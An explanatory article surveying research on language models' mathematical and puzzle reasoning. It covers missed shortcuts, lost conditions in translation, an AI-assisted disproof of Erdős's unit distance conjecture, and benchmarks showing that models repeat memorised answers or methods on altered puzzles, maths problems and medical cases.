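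Missing a shortcut often only wastes effort, because a long calculation usually gives the right answer, but it can also cause mistakes. The special prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by only 1 point on two-digit problems but by 15 points on eight-digit ones. Some of this gain may be due to the 512-token output limit, since the models may have run out of space for long calculations. The smaller models gained nothing. Qwen3-8B lost 8 to 10 points on problems with a weak shortcut or none, apparently because it tried to use one anyway.

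Zhuang and colleagues then asked the models whether each problem could be solved much faster with mental arithmetic or a clever observation:

| Model | Correctly said yes | Correctly said no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 89% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 97% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 21% |

When asked, the models that had not used most of the good shortcuts while solving problems answered that almost every problem had one. The test may be a little unfair, because one of the benchmark's examples of a problem with no shortcut is 47 × 40, which many people would solve by multiplying 47 by 4 and adding a zero. Even so, a model that answers yes every time is not checking whether the shortcut applies. The models were also poor at writing pairs of matching problems, one with a shortcut and one without. Between 2% and 24% of their attempts passed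 all the checks, and they often used numbers that looked round but were still awkward to multiply, such as 4,800 × 2,100. All five models are small or old by current standards, so the exact rates probably don't apply to the best models today.

*Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 242 maths puzzles and 236 logic puzzles, among the hardest on the puzzle website Braingle. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, classified the solutions as creative, where an insight makes the problem much smaller, or brute force, where the solver tries one possibility after another. Every model solved many puzzles without brute force, but also used it on some puzzles where the human solution relied on insight. Stronger models and models given a hint did this less.

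In one puzzle, the solver must find a six-digit number from several clues. One long-winded clue involves adding the number to five rearranged versions of itself. These are its rotations, so each digit appears once in every position, and the total is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. For 416723, the digits add up to 23 and the total is 2,555,553. The human solution began with this clue, which left few candidates. The o3 model kept the clue until last and added the six numbers directly.

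Models used brute force more often on puzzles where they couldn't accurately summarise the human solution. This suggests that they sometimes couldn't grasp the insight behind it, whereas changing the prompt was enough to get them to use the arithmetic shortcuts.

### Conditions that get lost in translation

Restating a problem in familiar terms is often the first step in solving it, but it is easy to lose a condition when doing so. Han and colleagues had o3 rewrite 30 of the hardest maths puzzles in the style of competition problems. Of the rewrites, 24 were equivalent to the originals, and the other six had small omissions, such as a missing constraint.

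In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of loss in more advanced mathematics. They asked seven models to translate statements from one branch of mathematics into the language of a more general one, such as from vector spaces to modules. A vector space is a collection of objects, such as arrows, that one can add together and multiply by numbers from a field, a system like the real numbers in which one can divide by anything except zero. A module is similar, but its numbers may come from a system without division, such as the whole numbers. Every vector space has a basis, a set of building blocks from which each element can be made in exactly one way, but some modules don't. A translator who replaces "vector space" with "module" must therefore add "over a field".

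The models' translations were equivalent to the originals at least 95.6% of the time where both applied. But 60.6% of the translations into the more general language covered more cases than the original, and none covered fewer. Of the translations into the less general language, 28.3% covered fewer cases and 0.3% covered more. When translating into the more general language, Claude Opus 5 widened the fewest statements (46.7%) and Claude Sonnet 5 the most (73.3%), although the differences between models could be due to chance.

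A wider statement can still be true, so the 60.6% is not an error rate. Wang and colleagues checked this for Claude Opus 5 on another set of statements from the same source. The model kept the original scope in six of the 12 statements that would become false without the condition, and in none of the 21 where the condition made no difference. A mathematician might be happy with a more general theorem in those 21 cases, but not with the six in the first group where the model failed to keep the scope.

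Without special instructions, Claude Opus 5 wrote out the necessary condition in 8 of 37 translations. When the prompt asked for every condition needed, it did so in 33. However, it also kept redundant conditions more often when translating in the other direction (25 of 37, up from 19). The instruction seems to have made the model more thorough in general, but not much better at identifying which conditions were needed.

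### A proof that carried number theory into geometry

The most impressive examples of transfer come from research mathematics. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose reasoning models, with no special training for mathematics, had disproved Paul Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture. The model's route is unusually well documented, because *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), simplifies the proof and explains where its ideas came from.

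The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from the grid by rescaling it. Each point well inside the grid has four neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances of 5 into distances of 1. Larger grids allow distances that occur in even more directions, but the number of pairs per point rises very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could make the number of pairs grow as fast as n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. The model disproved this by showing that the number of pairs can grow that fast for some such δ.

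The link to number theory starts with Erdős's own grid, where each point (a, b) can be written as the number a + bi, with i the square root of −1. Here some ordinary primes split into factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is one unit from zero. Each additional prime that splits gives another choice of factors, and so more directions in which points can be one unit apart. Erdős's method gets more directions by using more and larger primes, which requires a larger grid.

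The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. In systems of higher "degree", called number fields, a single prime can split into many factors, so the number of available directions can grow exponentially with the degree. The numbers form a grid in a many-dimensional space. The proof takes the grid points within a bounded region and projects them onto a plane, where pairs that differ by a unit-length number are one unit apart.

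Most of the tools already existed:

| Known tool | Earlier use | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The grid as a number system | Erdős's arrangement of points | The starting point, with a number system of growing degree |
| A pigeonhole argument about prime factors | Finding one suitable number in a field | Finding a huge supply of unit-length numbers |
| Infinite "towers" of number fields | Error-correcting codes and packing spheres | Supplying fields of ever higher degree whose numbers don't spread out too much |
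| Ways to control which primes split in a tower | Building towers with many split primes | Making the chosen primes split at every level |

These tools, too, apply only under certain conditions. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich guarantees that a tower never ends if a certain group of symmetries has few enough relations among its generators (the basic symmetries that produce all the others). The number of relations must be at most a quarter of the square of the number of generators. The example that Alon and colleagues work out has five generators and at most six relations, which is just within the limit of 25/4, or 6.25. A later computer-checked version of the proof, described in *Beyond the Library* (2026), runs to 14,831 lines and takes only two earlier results for granted, this theorem and a bound by Shafarevich on the number of relations.

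The model had to do more than apply Erdős's method in a new number system. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that the most natural generalisation keeps the number system fixed and adds more points. This gives the same bound as Erdős's grid in every system, so it gives no reason to expect that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree and found nothing. Raising the degree had seemed too hard to control. In its chain of thought, the model treated the high degree of some constructions as a reason to investigate them, writing, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

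Familiar beliefs may have held people back. Timothy Gowers, who also contributed to the paper, had thought about the problem a little but never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if asked to look for one, but there was no particular reason to ask. She also warns that one success doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. The case is strong evidence that a model can carry methods into a distant field and adapt them, but it doesn't show how reliably models do so.

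It is also unclear how widely the new method will apply. Fanelli (2026), in *The Next Fourier Transform*, distinguishes solving a problem from making it permanently easier to transfer methods between many problems. Four mathematicians have already used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. But Sawin found serious obstacles to using the method on two problems that seem even closer to the original: counting unit distances in three dimensions, and finding the smallest number of different distances among points in a plane. In both, each helpful prime improves the count by too little to offset the loss from using a more complicated number system.

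## Answering the famous puzzle instead of the altered one

A remembered answer is correct for far fewer problems than a remembered method, and a small edit to a famous puzzle can make its usual answer wrong. Since 2024, researchers have collected hundreds of these altered problems and compared models' performance on the original and edited versions.

### A river crossing that needs one trip

One puzzle in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* is about four people who want to cross a river with 20 kilograms of supplies. Alex weighs 90 kilograms, Brook 80, Chris 60 and Dusty 40. In the original, their boat can carry 100 kilograms, and the solver has to find the smallest number of crossings. Only Chris and Dusty are light enough to share the boat, so they have to do most of the rowing:

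1. Chris and Dusty cross, and Dusty brings the boat back.
2. Alex crosses alone, and Chris brings the boat back.
3. Chris and Dusty cross, and Dusty brings the boat back.
4. Brook crosses with the supplies, and Chris brings the boat back.
5. Chris and Dusty cross for the last time.

That makes nine crossings, which is the minimum. Each return trip brings at least one person back, so getting all four across takes at least three trips with two people aboard. Alex and Brook each need a trip as well, which makes five trips over and four back.

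The altered version changes only the boat's capacity, which is now 300 kilograms. The people and supplies weigh 290 kilograms together, so everyone can cross at once.

The June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered five. It added up the weights correctly and noted that 290 kilograms was within the limit, but in the same sentence it wrote that "they can't all go at once because the boat can only carry 300kg". It then planned three trips over and two back, and defended the plan by falsely claiming that, with Alex and Brook in the boat, the remaining 130 kilograms of capacity would not be enough for Chris, Dusty and the supplies, which together weigh 120.

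Five is not the answer to the original puzzle either, and one of the planned trips carries 170 kilograms, so the model did take the new limit into account for single trips. It seems to have reused the idea that people in such puzzles must ferry back and forth. That idea applies only when the group is too heavy for the boat, and the model's sum had just shown that it was not.

### How often models fail on trivial edits

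In April 2024, Williams and Huckle tested seven models for *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (2024), using 30 questions they considered easy for adults, including some altered puzzles. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at 38%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 35%, while the 14 people who took the test averaged 86%. One question resembled the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has no prize. Switching to the remaining door then wins two times out of three. In the altered version, the host offers a different door without opening any, so switching gives no advantage. Claude 3 Opus identified the question as the Monty Hall problem and recommended switching.

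The GitHub user cpldcpu (2024) collected similar prompts in *Misguided Attention*. One is a trolley problem in which the five people on the track are already dead. In another, a farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage has to get only the goat across the river, which takes one trip. Every model cpldcpu tried on this prompt gave the long solution to the famous puzzle. By January 2025, cpldcpu was reporting that models had steadily improved on the collection, especially since OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1.

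These collections contain only altered questions, or mix them with other kinds, so they do not show how well the same models do on the originals. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* pairs 97 well-known puzzles with trivialised versions. Human judges marked the final answers:

| Model | Original puzzles | Trivialised versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 79.4% | 17.5% |
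| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 63.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 68.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 87.6% | 74.2% |

Every model scored lower on the trivial versions, by 13 to 62 percentage points, though newer models lost less. Because the test includes only edits that fooled large models, the right-hand column probably overstates how often such edits cause errors, and it may be unfair to the models used to select them. Even so, o1's gap is striking, since it solved 87% of the hard puzzles but only 60% of the trivial ones.

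### Familiarity or difficulty?

The models might have scored low on the trivial versions because they are bad at these easy problems, rather than because of the famous originals. To test this, the researchers had a model rewrite 64 of the trivialised puzzles, each in a new setting but with the same logic and answer.

One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, and proving this takes some number theory. The trivialised version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them end up maroon. In the rewrite, the chameleons become football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. When supporters of two teams meet, both switch to the third. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off in the same way, and then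 everyone supports Chelsea.

A model that fails on the trivial chameleons because it cannot work out the pairing should also fail on the football fans. If it fails only on the chameleons, the reasoning was not too hard for it, and the resemblance to the famous puzzle is the likely cause. The scores on the 64 problems were:

| Model | Original | Trivialised | Trivialised, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
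| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |

All nine models did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points and by about 11 on average.

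Part of this gain could come from how the researchers selected problems. They kept a trivialised puzzle only if large models got it wrong, but kept a rewrite only if the model that wrote it (o1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash) solved it. If some wordings of a problem are harder for models than others, for reasons unrelated to the puzzle's fame, this selection would favour harder wordings among the trivialised puzzles and easier ones among the rewrites. Models would then do better on the rewrites even if familiarity had no effect.

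The two models that wrote the rewrites gained 13 points on average, compared with 10 for the other seven, which suggests that the selection did not mainly favour those two. o1 solved only 59% of the rewrites, so the selection did not leave only problems that o1 could solve reliably. However, the rewrites may be clearer than the trivialised puzzles, which would help every model, and these scores cannot rule that out. A fairer test would select both sets in the same way.

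Familiarity also explains only part of the drop. o1 scored 27 points lower on the trivial versions than on the originals, and regained only 9 of those points in the new setting. Some of the puzzles may still have been recognisable, or o1's score on the originals may have been high partly because it had memorised their answers.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) provides some evidence for both explanations. It compares famous probability paradoxes with disguised versions that have the same structure. Models had an advantage with the famous wording, and those working without a chain of thought, including GLM 5 and Grok 4, did worst. Some stronger models recognised the source despite the disguise. In one problem where the right choice was not to switch, several models still gave the famous answer, "switch". Resemblance to a famous problem can therefore raise or lower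 a model's score, depending on whether the known answer is correct.

### What the wrong answers contain

The wrong answers provide more direct evidence. For eight of the models in the 97-puzzle test, human annotators checked whether each solution to a trivialised puzzle contained assumptions or steps from the original. By the reported scores and counts, these models gave 477 wrong answers, 392 of which (82%) contained such material. The choice of edits affects how common these errors are, but it does not explain why the solutions contain steps from the original puzzle.

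In the famous Linda problem, people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Bank teller is more likely, because two things can't be more likely together than either is alone. The trivialised version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in that movement. o1 chose bank teller and explained at length why a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts, although neither option was a combination.

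In another case, o1 changed the facts to fit the famous answer. The original riddle is to work out how many ducks there are if two are ahead of a duck, two are behind a duck and one is in the middle. The answer is three, in a row. In the altered version, two ducks are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left, so there are five ducks. o1 answered three and explained that the chicken was one of the ducks, nicknamed "Chicken". The model that took the infertile rabbits to be only temporarily infertile also changed the facts.

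The annotators also found material from the original puzzle in 54 correct solutions. Given 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, o1 worked through the original's number theory, found that it did not rule out all of them ending up one colour, and correctly answered yes. It did not notice that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) named their test, *PHANTOM RECALL*, after this kind of error. They wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles, each with a different answer from the original. They report that leading models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variations, as judged by three people, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%. These versions date from October 2024 to May 2025. Five small open models scored between 22.1%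 (Mistral 7B) and 49.7% (Qwen 2.5 7B).

Some of these failures are open to dispute. In one classic puzzle, three ants start at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a head-on collision only if they all go the same way, which happens in two of eight cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variation, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the expected answer is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. One model's explanation was that it had read the phrase as picking a direction at random, which is defensible because a random choice requires more than one option.

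In another variation, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using a bridge or getting any fur wet. The familiar version's answer, that the river was frozen, doesn't fit a hot day, but the intended answer, that the dog is bald, is not obvious. Debatable answers like this one make the best model's 40% failure rate somewhat less alarming.

To find out where solutions went wrong, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues examined individual steps in 50 solutions by the open models. Each step draws a conclusion from a premise. Between 46% and 51% of the steps were sound, depending on the model. Another 25% to 35% reached a wrong conclusion, from either a correct or a faulty premise. Fewer than 6% reached a correct conclusion from a faulty premise, and most of the rest only restated something.

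The most common problems with premises were too little evidence for the conclusion (24% to 27%), assumptions that the puzzle did not support (21% to 23%) and misreported facts (18% to 22%). Small differences between these categories mean little, because GPT-4o sorted the errors and agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time. The categories also do not identify what caused an error. A model may have taken an unsupported assumption from the famous puzzle or made it up, so the percentages do not show how many errors came from recall.

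### Warnings and worked examples

If models mistake the edit for a misprint, telling them that the text is correct should largely solve the problem. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Recitation over Reasoning* with RoR-Bench, a set of Chinese problems at roughly primary-school level. Its 158 text pairs and 57 image pairs each consist of a common problem and a version with a small change that requires a completely different solution. In one common problem, for example, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour, and the solver has to find when they meet. In the modified version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

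On the text problems, models scored 52 points lower on the modified versions on average. Yan and colleagues then added a notice to the prompt, which guaranteed that the problem was correct and asked the model to follow its literal meaning. They also tried worked examples, either the original problem with its solution or five other modified problems with theirs. The table gives results for six leading models from late 2024 and early 2025:

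| Model | Original | Modified | Modified, with notice | Modified, with original as example and notice | Modified, with five modified examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86% | 30% | 41% | 49% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 27% | 37% | 41% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86% | 25% | 31% | 38% | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86% | 23% | 26% | 29% | 28% |
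| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 82% | 21% | 32% | 35% | 33% |

Across all the models, the notice alone raised scores on the modified problems by only about 5 points, so misprints probably explain only a small part of the failures. The notice also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for instance by refusing to say whether a game was fair because the problem had not defined "fair".

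Models did better on the modified problems when the prompt included the original problem and its solution, so that they could compare the two texts and find the difference. The five modified examples also helped. But for each of the nine models in the main comparison, the best score on the modified problems was still far below its score on the originals. The gap ranged from 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 57 for DeepSeek R1.

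Part of the drop comes from problems with no solution, which make up 32 of the 158 modified text problems. Models rarely recognised that these were unsolvable; o1 got 14% of them right and R1 got 3%. This may reflect a general expectation that problems have answers, rather than recall of one particular answer. However, leaving these problems out would raise o1's overall score on the modified set only from 30% to 34%, and R1's from 23% to 28%. Showing the models another unsolvable problem and including the notice worked quite well for some of them, raising GPT-4.5's score on these problems from 13% to 58%, but R1 reached only 11%.

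The image problems, many of which use famous optical illusions, show a similar pattern. GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-4o had the three highest scores on the originals, between 87% and 91%, and the three lowest on the modified versions, between 15% and 19%. Yan and colleagues noticed that these models tended to name the illusion, while the Claude models usually did not. Naming the illusion helps a model recall the standard explanation, which is wrong for a modified picture or question.

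Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a longer prompt, in which they told the model to read the problem twice, solve it step by step and check the result against the question. They also told it not to use memorised solutions, unstated assumptions or "standard" interpretations, and allowed it to say that information was missing. The five open models gained between 4.7 points (Llama 3.1, from 30.9% to 35.6%) and 10.1 points (InternLM, from 26.8% to 36.9%). Williams and Huckle let models ask clarifying questions before answering, which raised GPT-4 Turbo from 38% to 52%, though the replies may have drawn attention to the unusual detail. All of these remedies helped, but none came close to solving the problem for the models of the time.

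### Results from 2026

More recent models still make these mistakes when they answer without a long chain of thought. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

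Nine models answered each question ten times, with a one-sentence explanation, and 100 people each answered six questions. The last column of the table comes from a separate memory test, in which the models saw the first 40% of each original riddle and had to continue it word for word:

| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
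| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

In the first half of 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 still got more than half of the altered riddles wrong under these conditions. In 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model looked for a trick when the plain reading was enough. This kind of error includes more than repeating a remembered answer, since a model can also treat a question as a riddle and invent a new trick for it.

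Fascendini and colleagues ran all the models without extended reasoning, so their results may not apply to the same models with it turned on. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of varied reasoning tasks, includes an altered river crossing. A traveller who weighs 60 kilograms has a wolf, a goat, a cabbage and a dove, and the raft can carry 70 kilograms. The wolf and the goat weigh 10 kilograms each, the cabbage and the dove weigh 1 each, and holding the dove provides 5 kilograms of lift. The traveller can therefore hold the dove while taking the wolf and the cabbage across, return with the dove and fetch the goat, which takes three crossings instead of the seven in the original puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark, all at their highest reasoning settings, averaged 0.80 out of 1 on this problem. The grading gives partial credit, so the average is not the share of correct answers.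 The result suggests that recent models can often handle an altered crossing when they reason at length, though this is only one problem.

The comparison with people is imperfect because few of the participants knew the riddles, and the researchers excluded answers from those who did. A model trained on many copies of the cowboy riddle is more like a person who knows it well, who might also bring up the horse. Similarly, people who had practised Luchins's water-jar formula kept using it.

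The memory test supports the idea that knowing the original riddle causes some of the errors. An increase of one standard deviation in the similarity between a model's continuation of a riddle and the real text was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the original and 24% lower odds of solving the altered version. But a model that can reproduce a riddle can still solve the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 13 of the 30 riddles almost word for word, as many as Claude Opus 4.6, and got 86% of the altered ones right.

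## Applying a known method where its conditions fail

A harmful shortcut can be harder to spot when a model reuses a known method than when it repeats a famous answer, because all the arithmetic may be correct.

Suppose ten people sit at a round table and an organiser picks three of them at random. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten, and in ten of those the three sit together, one for each person who could be in the middle.

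Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, changed the problem so that the three people present in a particular order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to pick three people in order. There are ten choices for the second presenter and two for which neighbour goes first, which gives 10 × 2 = 20 ways to meet the condition. The probability is therefore 20/720, or 1/36.

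Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that the three presenters must sit in a row, but it treated this as the only requirement and answered 1/12. If the people in seats 1, 2 and 3 present in the order 1, 3, 2, they sit in a row but the first two presenters aren't neighbours. Only two of the six possible orders work, so the correct answer is a third of 1/12, or 1/36. The original method counts groups without regard to order, so it applies only when order doesn't matter.

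When Huang and colleagues gave Claude the problem 20 times, it was right half the time, and they attributed 30% of the wrong answers to Claude reducing the problem to the original one.

### Small edits that call for a new method

The round-table problem is one of 279 in the benchmark. Twelve PhD students started from the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions, and edited each one in two ways. The simple edit, usually a change of numbers, leaves the original method usable. The hard edit changes about as little of the text but makes the method fail, for instance by removing a symmetry it relied on. Both edits change the answer, so a model that repeats the original answer is wrong. The models were not allowed to run code, because a brute-force search would have solved many of the problems.

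Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, including these:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8% | 77.4% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

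The simple edits hardly affected the strongest models, so those models were not just repeating memorised answers. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in maths, showed the pattern expected from memorisation. On problems from MATH's training set, it solved 32% of the originals but only 7% of the simple edits. On problems from the test set, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the simple edits.

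All 18 models did worse on MATH-Perturb's hard edits than on the original problems, but this doesn't prove that they misused the original method. The hard edits were meant to require deeper understanding and more advanced skills, so a model that had never seen the originals would probably do worse on them too. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes this criticism. Trivialised puzzles such as the one-trip river crossing avoid this problem because their edits make them easier. A fairer test would compare each hard version with an equally hard one in an unfamiliar setting, much as the football fans replaced the chameleons.

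The wrong solutions are more direct evidence. Huang and colleagues looked at hard problems that a model got wrong even though it had solved the original or the simple version. After inspecting 20 errors, they estimated that memorised techniques or assumptions caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Other errors included arithmetic slips, missed cases and unjustified claims.

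With a sample of only 20, the true share of o1-mini's errors that came from memorisation could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The model got about 60 of the hard problems wrong. If 40% of those errors came from memorisation, and the model would otherwise have solved the problems, memorisation would explain about 9 of the 16 percentage points it lost. My guess is that misuse of known methods explains a substantial part of the drop, but the evidence is too thin to say how much.

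One of o1-mini's errors shows that a model can adapt the method and still answer the wrong question. The original problem asks for all whole numbers n that satisfy

⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The only solution is 5. The edited version replaces the 4 with 9 and the 2 under n with 3, and asks for the smallest solution, which is 10. o1-mini did the new algebra correctly and found both solutions, 10 and 13, but then gave both as its answer, as the original question would require. It made this mistake in 5 of 20 attempts and no other kind.

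Checking only whether a model repeats the original problem's answer would miss this error. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the wrong answers to hard edits matched that answer.

### Putting the original problem in the prompt

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly all the models on the simple edits, where they could follow the same steps with new numbers.

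On the hard edits, the example fixed between 24% and 40% of the large proprietary models' errors, but these models also got many problems wrong that they had previously solved. Most models gained less than 5 points overall. The original solution contains useful mathematics, but it also shows a method that no longer works.

Some of these changes would have happened without the example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the round-table problem in only half its attempts, so running it again would often turn a right answer into a wrong one. The number of new errors therefore overstates how often the example misled the models. Yan and colleagues found a similarly small overall gain when they showed models the original version of a modified primary-school problem.

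All the models in the table are old, and some later ones did well on edited competition problems. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote problems from two American competitions to make them harder and tested 23 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. On average, the models lost 21.7% of their original score. But OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.7% on both versions of the harder competition and fell only from 100% to 97.5% on the other. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model, fell from 16.7% to 3.3% on the harder competition and from 60% to 32.5% on the other. Because the rewritten problems were harder as well as less familiar, the average drop can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone, but o3-mini's results show that such rewrites need not cause a large drop.

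### New names and numbers

An earlier and better-known test changed only surface features. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. According to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the main findings were that scores varied between versions of the same question, fell when the numbers changed, and fell by up to 65% when the researchers added an irrelevant clause. The researchers, most of them at Apple, took the last result as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

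The known method still works after each of these edits, so a model that reuses it should do well. A lower score could mean that the model had memorised answers or that it made more mistakes with awkward numbers. The irrelevant clause tests whether a model gets distracted, and later models sometimes did too. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) includes an example in which o3 tried to use irrelevant numbers in its solution.

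The study also drew criticism for its statistics from Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), whose *Towards more rigorous evaluations* used it as a case study of why language-model research needs basic statistical analysis. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a score a few points lower on a new version may be due to chance.

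Later results depend heavily on the model. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that edits as small as a new name, or "5 dollars" in place of "$5", changed the answers of three widely used models on 28.8% to 45.1% of grade-school problems. But the current version of *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* describes a 2026 benchmark in which frontier models were largely resilient to 13 kinds of textual change to competition problems. The best models now seem to cope well with surface changes in mathematics, though this doesn't show that they detect when a method stops working.

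### A finding that should change the diagnosis

Doctors also rely on familiar patterns, and a single fact can make the usual diagnosis wrong. Suppose a 22-year-old man has sudden, sharp chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat, low oxygen and a family history of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). If he has had a pneumothorax himself, he probably has another. If he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, he is more likely to have a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs.

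In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 5,383 pairs of medical cases covering 49 diseases and named it after the Einstellung effect. Each pair has a control case and a "trap" case, in which a language model replaced the findings that distinguish the control's disease from a close competing diagnosis. At least two of three AI judges had to agree that the new findings pointed to the competing diagnosis. Four physicians also reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found that 96% met their standards. In one example, a model diagnosed a pneumothorax in both the control and the trap case.

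The main measure, the bias trap rate, covers only pairs where the model gets the control case right. It is the share of these pairs where the model repeats that diagnosis for the trap case. The last column below, calculated from the published scores, is the share of these pairs where it switches to the correct diagnosis. In the rest, it gives some other diagnosis.

| Model | Control case correct | Kept the old diagnosis | Switched correctly |
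|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.2% | 46.1% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 54.2% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.9% | 36.7% | 21% |
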